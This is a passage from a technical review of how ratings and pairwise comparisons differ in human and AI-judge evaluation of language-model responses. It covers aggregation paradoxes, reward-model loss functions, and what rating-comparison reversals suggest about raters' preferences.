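Ties were the correct answer for the matched responses, however, because the judges were told to consider only the formatting rules. A judge could produce those ties by recognising equal quality or by giving nearly everything the same score. A test by Tripathi and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They paired a response that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and then made the rule-breaking response more assertive. The two larger judges became much less accurate in side-by-side comparisons, especially when the response broke only one or two rules, but their scores identified the better response about as well as before. A judge that gave everything the same score could not have done that, so the scores' resistance to style is not just a product of ties, at least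 for assertiveness and rules that are easy to check.

The 35 percent figure is less reliable as a measure of the effect of style. The experiment had no control in which the other model rephrased the losing response without making it more assertive, wordy or flattering. Any rewrite would probably have changed some winners, particularly in close pairs. The average rates for the three styles were also almost identical, at 35.5, 35.2 and 34.9 percent, which would be a coincidence if each style had a separate appeal. And on MT-Bench's open-ended questions, a judge could reasonably consider a more courteous or confident answer better.

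Even so, the test with broken rules goes against the prominence effect, since the judges gave the main criterion less weight when comparing responses than when scoring them. It also contrasts with Landesberg's results for GPT-5. When GPT-5 had scored two responses equally, it usually picked the better one, according to the reference labels, when comparing them. Both results could arise if judging responses side by side makes all small differences easier to detect, including differences in style that the judge should ignore.

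## When averages and votes choose different winners

A group's ratings and comparisons can favour different responses even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three people score responses A and B from 1 to 7, and each then chooses the one they scored higher.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 3 | +4 | A |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 | B |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 | B |
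| Group | 5.00 on average | 4.33 on average | +0.67 on average | B, by 2 votes to 1 |

Response A wins on the average rating, and response B wins the vote. The mismatch rate is zero for the individual raters but 100 percent for the group. No rater made a mistake, changed their mind or judged different qualities in the two formats, so a conflict like this is not evidence of unstable preferences.

### Strength and number of supporters

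The average includes the size of the gap between each rater's scores, so it measures the total strength of the group's preferences. The vote counts only how many raters prefer each response. If the scores are accurate, choosing A produces more satisfaction overall, while choosing B gives more people the response they prefer, and a developer could reasonably want either outcome.

With three raters and no ties, the two rules conflict only if the rater in the minority has a larger gap than the other two combined. If the three gaps came independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so that people on the whole liked both responses equally, the average and the vote would favour different responses on roughly 16 percent of pairs. The rate falls as raters agree more.

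Some of the opposite winners in the human data from Bansal and colleagues may have come about this way, since the team appears to have averaged the workers' ratings but taken a majority of their comparisons. This can't explain the disagreements among the Birmingham students, because Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's ratings with that student's own choices. If the same person scores both responses, researchers can avoid the problem by finding which response each rater scored higher and then taking a vote in both formats.

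The rule for combining scores can change the result even when no people are involved. In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 296 evaluations that scored language systems with automatic formulas. They used the same scores to rank the systems in two ways, first by average score and then by how often each system beat the others on the same test item. The two rankings had different systems in first place in 40 percent of the evaluations, although they disagreed on the order of only 9 percent of all pairs of systems.

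Peyrard and colleagues recommend counting wins because a few extreme scores can determine an average. When the two disagree, trusting the average means believing that the better system does worse on most of the test. They argue that if a few hard items matter more than the many easy ones, the test should contain more hard items. But to decide how many more, a developer would need to know how much each item matters, and counting wins leaves that information out. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) concludes that either rule can pick the wrong system. In one of its examples, the system with the best average significantly outperformed only three of its nine rivals in pairwise comparisons.

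But the two rules often agree. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, annotators said whether one response was slightly or much better than another. Taking the strength of these preferences into account did not change the ranking of the models.

### What averaging ratings assumes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, identify the conditions required for average ratings to show which of two text-generation systems people prefer. They treat a system as a lottery whose prizes are texts. A rating estimates the utility of one text, and the average rating estimates the system's expected utility to a reader.

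This approach assumes that people prefer whichever system has the higher expected utility. Economists derive that rule from four conditions on a person's preferences, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt that one of these conditions, independence, always holds. Independence means that if someone prefers system X to system Y, mixing the same share of a third system into both should not change that preference. But if the third system sometimes produces offensive text, a company might find both mixtures unusable and have no preference between them, even though one still has the higher average.

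Averaging also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 is worth as much as moving from 4 to 5. Combining different people's ratings further requires the raters to agree on the best and worst possible texts and give them the same scores. Translators who see a correct and an incorrect reference translation might come close to agreeing, but readers of stories can't, because a story can be excellent in too many different ways.

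The paper also proves that coarse scales can reverse a preference between systems. Although rounding cannot reverse the order of two individual scores, it can reverse the order of two averages, as in this invented example.

| | Utility of X | Score of X | Utility of Y | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3.4 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

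The rater gets more utility from X, but Y has the higher average score. If r is the amount that rounding adds to a utility, and X has the higher average utility, the ratings favour Y whenever

average utility of X − average utility of Y < average r of Y − average r of X

In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that raters always round up, but the inequality is the same. Rounding can change the difference between two averages by at most one point, so it can reverse the order of two systems only if they are close in quality. To do so, it must also favour one system consistently. Over many varied texts, r will probably average about the same for both systems, so these reversals may be rare.

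### Ratings of stories and judgments of writers

As an alternative, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking people directly how likely it is that one system is better than another. They tested this with 90 crowdworkers, who read five stories by each of five writers. The writers were one human and four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). For five pairs of writers, the crowdworkers gave the percentage chance that one was better. They then rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5.

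The team expected people to prefer each GPT-3 model to the next smallest, to prefer the human to ada, and to have no preference between the human and davinci. In the table, a positive rating gap means that the first writer named was rated higher.

| Expected result | Average chance that the first writer is better | Significant at | Average rating gap | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human better than ada | 58.0% | 10% level | +0.82 | 1% level |
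| Babbage better than ada | 68.8% | 1% level | +0.64 | 1% level |
| Curie better than babbage | 63.0% | 1% level | +0.32 | Not significant |
| Davinci better than curie | 57.5% | 1% level | +0.24 | Not significant |
| Human and davinci equal | 54.4% | Not significant | −0.39 | 10% level |

The probability judgments produced all five expected results and the ratings produced two, but these counts depend on a lenient threshold for significance. At the more common 5 percent level, the probability judgments no longer show that the human was better than ada, and the ratings no longer show a difference between the human and davinci. The probability judgments would then produce four of the expected results and the ratings three.

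The expected results are not all equally fair as a standard. It seems reasonable to expect larger GPT-3 models to write better stories, and all three rating gaps between model sizes were in the expected direction. The expected tie between the human and davinci is harder to defend. It rests on an earlier finding that people could not tell human text from davinci's, but readers can prefer one text without knowing which one a human wrote. The team also cut the human stories so that none was longer than the longest machine-written story for the same prompt. Readers may have had good reason to prefer a complete story by davinci to a human story without its ending.

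The test also gave the probability judgments an advantage, because people based them on five stories per writer but rated only one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky respond that rating all 25 stories would have been too much work and that their tests had very high power, so they were almost certain to detect gaps of the size observed. But two of the rating gaps were not significant, so the tests cannot have had that much power for those gaps. Rating more stories might have been enough to recover the expected order.

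Averaging probabilities can also favour the option with fewer supporters. If one person is 100 percent sure that X is the better writer and two others put the chance at 40 percent, the average is 60 percent in favour of X, although most of the group leans towards Y. The average gives more weight to people who are more confident, whether or not they care more about the difference.

### Four methods and the same eight texts

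In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (2025), Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, tested whether the evaluation method affects the ranking of models. They randomly divided 20 people into four groups of five, and each group used a different method to judge the same eight texts, two each from GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Luminous Base. All the texts answered the same question, about why an organisation conducts listening tests.

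| Place | Ratings from 1 to 5 (average) | Yes/no criteria (number of yes answers) | Pairwise comparisons (wins) | Best-worst choices (best minus worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (3.94) | GPT-4 (77) | GPT-4 (333) | GPT-4 (44) |
| 2 | Llama (2.89) | Llama (53) | Luminous (249) | Mistral (−6) |
| 3 | Luminous (2.81) | Luminous (51) | Llama (226) | Llama (−15) |
| 4 | Mistral (2.72) | Mistral (46) | Mistral (215) | Luminous (−23) |

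The paper's discussion of the results puts Mistral last under every method, but its published totals put Mistral second in the best-worst choices.

GPT-4 came first every time, but the order of the other models varied. The rankings from pairwise comparisons and best-worst choices had a correlation of zero, measured by Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both rankings put GPT-4 above the other three models but list those three in exactly opposite orders, so the two shares are equal.

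This could easily be chance. If both methods ordered the bottom three models at random, they would produce exactly opposite orders one time in six, and the table contains six pairs of methods. The ratings also separated second place from fourth by only 0.17 points. Popp and colleagues warn that five people per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between models. They calculate that a study would need 32 people for ratings and 285 to 382 for each of the other methods. The best-worst group also judged the texts only on honesty and comprehensibility, while the other groups used ten criteria, so the method was not the only difference.

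GPT-4 consistently came first largely because each model's total included one of its worst texts. The team generated 20 texts with each model and kept one of the best and one of the worst. Both of GPT-4's texts were sensible, with average ratings of 3.98 and 3.90, but the worse text from each of the other models was nonsense. The one from Luminous consisted of the letters A to E. If only each model's better text had counted, GPT-4 would have finished last in the ratings, the pairwise comparisons and the best-worst choices, and Luminous would have won all three.

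A ranking of so few models can also hide disagreement between judges. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two groups of people judged the same responses. The groups disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked six models identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have changed the ranking with a probability of 0.86.

### How much one improvement is worth

Strength of preference and number of wins can also conflict when one person judges several prompts. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. Model B wins two of the three prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar example in which the medical correction is worth 100 units of utility and each style improvement is worth 0.2, so model A is far better overall.

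They prove that choices between responses cannot settle such cases. For example, model A might be better than model B on a medical prompt, worse on a poetry prompt, and the same on everything else. Two people agree on which response is better for each prompt, but the one who cares more about medicine prefers A, and the one who cares more about poetry prefers B. Their choices between responses are identical, so any training method that uses only those choices must select the same model for both people, which will be wrong for one of them no matter how many choices the method has.

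The formula behind most reward models infers a larger gap in utility between two responses when people choose one of them more often. Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they would choose one without dangerous medical advice, so the formula would treat these improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair, which is too few to measure how often people would choose each response.

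This is a convincing objection to using choice rates to measure importance, but it doesn't apply to every kind of comparison. A developer could ask a person which of two improvements matters more, and enough answers would show how that person weighs different prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people the most they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. Five people provided over 25,000 such judgments, which took about 6 to 10 percent longer than plain choices. The amounts were hypothetical, and some of the data measured value against a reference improvement worth 1 unit instead of in money. They then trained models to make the difference between two responses' rewards match the stated amount.

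In the most direct test, people gave choices and amounts showing the strength of their preferences for three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for training on the choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on the amounts was right 44 times and training on the choices 16 times, with both counted as right when the person had no preference. Knowing the strength of preferences helped, although choices alone were usually sufficient.

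These results probably overstate the benefit. The same people stated the amounts and picked the overall winner, so they may have tried to make their answers consistent. The team also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it showed promising results.

In a simulation with the exact strength of every preference, training on strengths produced 50 percent more utility than training on choices. With the human data, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6 percent for stated amounts and 51.1 percent for choices. Weighting each case by the stated amount widened the gap, to 56.7 percent for amounts and 52.8 percent for choices. Training on choices did better on style, at 66.7 percent against 55.6 percent. Overall, the results fit the claim that stated amounts direct training towards larger improvements, though part of the weighted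 gain is expected because the method was trained on those amounts.

Developers can also record some information about preference strength without using money. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a method that trains reward models on graded comparisons and learns from the data how much weight to give each grade.

### Comparing strengths across people

Whitfill and Slocum treat the goal as satisfying one person, the model's developer, so their proof does not require comparing how strongly different people feel. Their dataset does require this comparison, because it combines dollar amounts from five people, and ten dollars may mean less to a wealthy rater than to a poor one. The team divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which gives everyone's answers the same spread. This corrects for differences in wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how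 much people care.

Ratings have the same problem. A rater's harshness cancels out when they score both responses, but someone who uses more of the scale produces larger gaps and has more influence on the average. In the three-person example, Rater 1's gap of 4 could mean that they care four times as much as each of the others, or only that they like to use extreme scores. The condition that everyone agree on the best and worst texts would limit differences in how people use the scale, but it would still assume that the distance between best and worst matters equally to everyone.

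A vote avoids these comparisons by giving everyone equal influence, however strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this could cost. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and people who choose between options with some randomness, as in the usual formula for reward models. A number β measures how closely the choices follow the utilities. If each person makes only one comparison, then for any method of combining the choices there are cases in which the best option has at least

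(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the average utility of the method's result. For β = 5, this is about 2.5. At that value, someone choosing between options with utilities of 1 and 0 would pick the better one 99.3 percent of the time, so even very reliable choices can lose a lot of information about strength.

That is a worst case, and the loss may be much smaller for ordinary sets of responses. Gölz and colleagues also measure the loss by averaging utilities across people. Someone who thinks strengths of preference can't be compared between people would reject this measure, and would have no reason to prefer response A in the three-person example just because its average is higher.

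## Effects on reward models and on which model is judged better

Developers train a reward model to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the judgments in its training data. They use one loss function for ratings and another for comparisons, so the feedback format affects how much of each judgment the reward model can learn from and which response it learns to favour.

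### The two loss functions

For ratings, Bansal and colleagues used the squared error:

loss = average of (σ(f(x, y)) − a)²

Here x is the prompt, y is one response, f(x, y) is the number the reward model outputs, and a is the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, which puts the model's output on the same scale as the rating. If a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 7 becomes 1, a rating of 5 becomes 0.67, and training pushes σ(f(x, y)) towards 0.67.

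For comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = average of −log σ(g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂))

In this formula, y₁ is the response the rater preferred, y₂ is the other response, and g is the reward model's output. The σ term is the probability of the rater's choice under the formula from Christiano and colleagues. The loss is 0.69 when both responses have the same reward. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred response's reward is 3 higher than the other's and rises to 3.05 when it is 3 lower.

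Suppose a rater scores four pairs of responses as 7 and 1, 7 and 6, 2 and 1, and 6 and 6, then makes comparisons that agree with those scores. The Bradley-Terry loss treats the first three pairs identically and cannot use the tie. Squared error on the ratings keeps the size of each gap and the position on the scale, and it uses the tie by moving the reward model's scores for both responses towards the same number. But if one of the two 6s is slightly better, the ratings don't record the difference.

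Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the rewards have no fixed zero. The best reward model from Wang and colleagues gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Their rating-trained models mostly gave rewards between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. A developer can use a rating-trained model to discard every response below a chosen quality, whereas a comparison-trained model can only rank responses to the same prompt.

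### Picking the best of 64 responses

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. After they dropped ties, about 24,600 comparisons remained, roughly as many as the ratings. Alpaca-7B then generated 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model was used to select the response it scored highest. Human raters judged the selected responses against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with a tie counting as half a win.

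| System | Win rate, human comparisons | Gain, human comparisons | Gain, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, random response | 33.9% | | |
| Picked by the rating-trained model | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Picked by the comparison-trained model | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Both reward models improved on a random response in both evaluation formats. The one trained on comparisons led the other by 5.9 points when people compared responses, but trailed it by 0.7 points when they rated them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format.

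The human results are too uncertain to establish that. The team plotted 95 percent confidence intervals but didn't print the numbers, so the margins here are rough estimates from the sample size. A win rate near 40 percent over 553 prompts has a margin of about 4 points either way, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 6. The 5.9-point lead is about as large as that margin, and the 0.7-point deficit amounts to four prompts. The claim depends on the change between the two formats, which is 6.6 points with a margin of about 8. These estimates treat the judgments as independent and ignore ties. The true margins are probably smaller, since both systems answered the same prompts.

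Noisier ratings would not fully explain the pattern, because they should shrink both systems' gains by the same proportion, and only the comparison-trained system's gain shrank much. However, the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

The team also ran three variations with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. In the first, it fine-tuned Alpaca on the responses each reward model picked. The second used a smaller reward model, RoBERTa-Large. The third converted the ratings into pairs, so that both reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss.

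| Variation | Comparisons: rating-trained | Comparisons: comparison-trained | Ratings: rating-trained | Ratings: comparison-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Alpaca | 42.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 43.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, ratings as pairs | 45.0% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 42.0% |

Evaluation in each format favoured the system trained on that format in every row, including the last, where a difference in loss functions can't be the reason. The three results are not independent, because they share the same prompts and the last two rows share a comparison-trained system. GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data, so a reward model trained on its comparisons should be good at predicting its later ones, including any quirks caused by the wording of the comparison prompt. The human evaluation avoids this problem, but it is the one with wide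 margins.

### Training on ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data more closely, using human ratings and human preferences for the same responses. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the better response a higher reward, averaged over four categories.

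The team tried two ways of using the strength of each preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If d is the preferred response's lead in reward, the losses are:

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss requires the preferred response to have a larger lead in reward when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss gives stronger preferences more weight and sets no required lead. If annotators marked a response "much better" and the reward model already scores it 1 point higher than the other response, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

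| Training data and loss (2024 results) | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best rating-trained and comparison-trained models scored 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback format matters little if training uses the strength of preferences. This seems fair, especially because they chose the saved version of each model by its RewardBench score, which makes small differences unreliable. RewardBench tests comparisons, so the result is also evidence against a strong version of the claim that evaluating in one format favours systems trained on that format.

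The score of 94.1 overstates the benefit of combining the formats. The team reached it by amplifying the change that training on comparisons had made to the rating-trained model's weights, using a factor tuned to two decimal places. Without this step, the combination scored 93.7, which is 0.7 points more than ratings alone.

Two findings support the idea that the comparisons contain information the ratings lack. Annotators often preferred one of two equally rated responses, and when the team replaced the comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings, the second stage of training brought no improvement, with a score of 92.9. But the derived pairs only repeated what the model had already learned from, while the real comparisons were new human judgments. A second, independent set of ratings might also have raised the score by averaging out errors. Without that control, the test shows that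 more judgments helped, but not whether they had to be in a different format.

Wang and colleagues also trained two language models with direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model instead of a separate reward model. The first learned from real comparisons and the second from pairs derived from ratings. On two tests where an AI judge compares responses with a baseline's, the first model scored higher, with 40.4 to the second's 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.8 to 47.7 on Arena Hard. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores each response out of 10, the models got 8.66 and 8.61. The model trained on real comparisons had a clear advantage when the judge compared responses and almost none when it scored them, which resembles the pattern Bansal and colleagues found. But the tests also use different questions, so the evaluation format may not be the reason.

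A later test on the same dataset strongly favoured ratings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Training on ratings gave a higher RewardBench score than training on comparisons for 37 of the 40, averaging 75.6 against 62.6.

Random guessing would score about 50, so many of the comparison-trained models had barely learned anything. Ahrabian and colleagues report that these models overfitted more and were less stable in training. They also had less information to learn from, because the team used the ordinary loss, which ignores preference strength, and the dataset leaves out pairs without a clear winner. The rating-trained models had some help from comparisons, which the team used to weight the five rated qualities.

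Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks with stronger models, which would reconcile their results with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, but their own figures are mixed. The gap was 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B but 15.8 for Gemma-2-9B, the model with the highest rating-trained score. The safer conclusion is that small models learned more easily from ratings in this setup.

### Training with ties and graded preferences

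Developers don't have to discard ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, replace the choice of a winner with a number Z. It is 1 if the first response is better, 0 if the second is better and 0.5 for a tie, with values in between for slight preferences. The loss for one pair is

−Z × log σ(d) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−d)

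where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. For a tie, the loss is smallest when d = 0, so training pulls the two rewards together. If "slightly better" counts as 0.8, the best lead is 1.39.

The method assumes that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If that share is 80 percent, labels without ties are 1 for 80 percent of raters and 0 for the rest. With ties, they could be 1 for 60 percent and 0.5 for 40 percent. Both sets average 0.8, but the labels with ties vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 0.40. According to the conference summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the intuition is that someone who sees no difference but must pick a winner adds noise whichever response they pick.

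Finer labels produced better reward models in the experiments, as their accuracy on RewardBench shows.

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, no ties | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the decided pairs with ties left Llama's accuracy almost unchanged (76.6 to 76.7 percent) and raised Gemma's from 83.2 to 84.9 percent. Even when three quarters of the pairs were ties, both models' accuracy was within a point of the starting level. Training only on ties failed, because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same reward.

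A tie can therefore be about as useful as a decided pair, at least under ideal conditions. A 27-billion-parameter reward model, not human raters, supplied the probabilities, and the team generated labels that averaged to them exactly. Human ties may be less useful if raters choose "equal" to save effort or avoid it because the instructions discourage it. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the response, but raters would then be predicting other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

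*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to give a reward model trained on comparisons a fixed scale. The model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the preferred response scores higher. Using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The team then labelled responses as good, normal or bad and trained the model to put their scores in the top, middle or bottom third of the scale. On a role-playing test, these labels raised the overall score from 68.1 to 70.2. They did not consistently improve results on general benchmarks, which the team attributes to rougher labels, written mostly by AI.

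### Which format brings AI judges closer to people

If one format is more accurate, AI judges using it should agree more with human experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) looked for this difference in twelve open models. The models judged counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts, on four qualities, including coherence and aggressiveness. They scored each reply separately and also compared replies in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the scores into implied winners and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each format matched the experts' judgments.

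Neither scoring replies nor comparing them was consistently better. The difference was not statistically significant for 454 pairs of replies to the same post (p = 0.073) or for 7,047 pairs of replies to different posts (p = 0.188). Some models did much better with scores. For coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.35 when scoring replies to the same post and 0.25 when comparing them. Other models gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs tied and their kappa was zero. The average therefore combines models that used the rating scale well with models that hardly used it.

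The experts had only rated the replies, and Alali and colleagues used those ratings to decide the "correct" winner of each pair. If each format favours its own kind of judgment, this should have given the models' scores an advantage over their comparisons, but it did not do so consistently. Experts would need to compare the same replies directly to show whether the models' comparisons match human comparisons any better.

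## Whether raters hold a single underlying preference

Measuring an AI judge against human experts makes sense only if the experts have preferences that the judge can match. Conflicts between ratings and comparisons cast some doubt on whether they do. A rater may have one preference and misreport it, or may apply several standards and weight them differently in each format. The rater may also form a preference only when asked, or have no preference between the two responses.

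### Four explanations and their predictions

A rater with a single underlying preference can still give ratings and rankings that disagree because of random error. Ratings and rankings can also disagree when a rater has several stable standards, such as accuracy and polish, but weighs them differently in each format.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic defends a more radical view, that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. They then build one on the spot, perhaps by starting from a convenient number and adjusting it, or by ignoring whatever the options have in common. His claim is about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it doesn't cover a rater who sees a chatbot get a simple sum wrong.

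Raters have to fill in the form even when they have no preference. Some are indifferent because the responses are equally good. Others cannot compare the responses. For example, one response might console a grieving person while the other explains how to arrange the funeral, and the rater may have no way to weigh comfort against practical help. Slovic quotes Krantz's suggestion that people's orderings may be only partial, because their goals share no common measure.

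Slightly improving one of two responses can help show whether a rater finds them equally good or can't compare them. If the two are exactly equal, correcting a typing error in one should make it the winner. If the rater still can't choose, the responses were not equal. The human studies that used both formats did not include this test, and their forms offered "equal" or "neither" but not "I can't compare these". A rater may also have no opinion, as most people have none about which of two polite greetings is better.

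| Explanation | Where the formats conflict | Direction of reversals | Repeated answers in one format |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference, reported with error | Mostly close pairs | Even, if both formats are equally noisy | Less consistent on close pairs |
| Several stable standards | Pairs in which each response is better in some respect, even if they differ greatly | Towards the quality that counts for more in that format | Consistent |
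| Preference constructed while answering | Complex or unfamiliar pairs | One way, if the format draws most raters to the same feature | Consistent only while wording, order and other cues stay the same |
| No preference | Equal pairs, incomparable pairs, or pairs nobody has a view about | Even, unless a habit such as picking the first response decides | Close to random, if raters must choose |

### The same reversal rate from four causes

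In the human data from Bansal and colleagues, the winner changed between formats in 34 percent of the pairs that had a winner in both. Each of these hypothetical raters would produce that reversal rate.

| Explanation | How the rater answers | Reversals between formats | Reversals between two rounds of one format | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Each format matches the rater's preference on 78% of pairs | 34% | 34% | Even |
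| Several standards | On 34% of pairs, accuracy decides the comparison and polish decides the ratings, with no errors | 34% | 0% | All one way |
| Construction | On half of pairs, the rater goes by accuracy or polish, whichever comes to mind: accuracy 80% of the time when comparing, 20% when rating | 34% | 16% | 94% one way |
| No preference | The rater picks at random on 68% of pairs and is consistent on the rest | 34% | 34% | Even |

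The reversal rate therefore can't identify the cause, and a mismatch rate is even less informative because it also counts ties. Repeating one format would help, but separating error from a lack of preference takes more than two rounds. Over ten rounds, the rater who makes errors would pick the same response about eight times on every pair. The rater who lacks some preferences would split about evenly on two thirds of pairs and pick the same response every time on the others. Real data would be less clear, because a very weak preference also produces a nearly even split.

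### Patterns that random error cannot explain

Error can produce reversals that mostly run one way, even when each rater holds a single preference. Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer the more accurate response, comparisons record a rater's preference correctly 90 percent of the time, and ratings do so 70 percent of the time. The more accurate response will then win the comparison but lose on ratings for 25 percent of pairs, and the opposite will happen for 9 percent. The imbalance arises because most raters prefer accuracy and the ratings are noisier.

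A better test is whether the majority favors a different response when the format changes. In this example, the accurate response wins under both formats, with 82 percent of comparisons and 66 percent of ratings. Random error can move both shares towards 50 percent but not past it, provided that each format gives the right answer more than half the time and is wrong equally often in both directions. Slovic describes an experiment in which the majority did change. Participants considered pairs of payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They chose the sooner, smaller payment 74 percent of the time but put a higher price on the later, larger one 75 percent of the time.

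The human studies of chatbot responses don't sort their reversals by accuracy or polish, so they can't show whether a majority changes sides in the same way. But the students who judged responses for Dsouza and Kovatchev provide another test. Weighted kappa between two students was 0.38 when both gave ratings, 0.40 when both made comparisons, and an estimated 0.31 when one rated and the other compared. Dividing the last figure by the level that the other two would predict gives

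0.31 / √(0.38 × 0.40) ≈ 0.8

If a single preference lies behind both formats, the judgments raters share when they rate should correlate at about 1 with those they share when they compare. Noisy answers would not lower this correlation, because different people's random errors are unrelated, and neither would a lack of preference. It would be lower if raters held several standards, or if they formed their preferences while answering and the format led most of them to the same considerations. The estimate of this correlation is rough, since rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, but it suggests that the two formats measure mostly the same thing.

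Indifference is also a poor general explanation of the evidence. In an early experiment, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until both were equally attractive, and later had them choose between the two. If they were indifferent, their choices should have split evenly, but they tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute. Adjusting the options was itself a response format, however, so the options may have been equally attractive only in that format. If raters are indifferent between two chatbot responses, they should tie them in both ratings and comparisons. In the human data from Bansal and colleagues, a tie in the ratings barely raised the chance of a tie in the comparison, although different people gave the ratings and the comparisons.

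Conflicts are concentrated in close pairs. Rater error would produce this pattern, but so would a change in how raters weigh different qualities, or a lack of preference between near-equal responses. Distant pairs would be more informative, but the few available results are mixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called a response "much better" preferred it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases, or 74 percent. A strong and lasting preference should repeat more often than that. But the participants were judging how a chatbot used their personal information, and some may have permanently changed their minds.

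Judgments can differ systematically between formats even when raters apply the same standard in both. The translators who marked accuracy errors side by side that they had missed in single translations may have valued accuracy equally both times. If so, their preference stayed the same, but they made a systematic error in one format because they had less information about the texts. Researchers can establish this for mistranslations, which anyone can check. When raters find a response warmer side by side than alone, researchers have no independent fact they can use to determine which judgment was mistaken.

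### What answers from different people can show

If one person rates response A higher and another chooses B, neither is being inconsistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* supports this with numbers.

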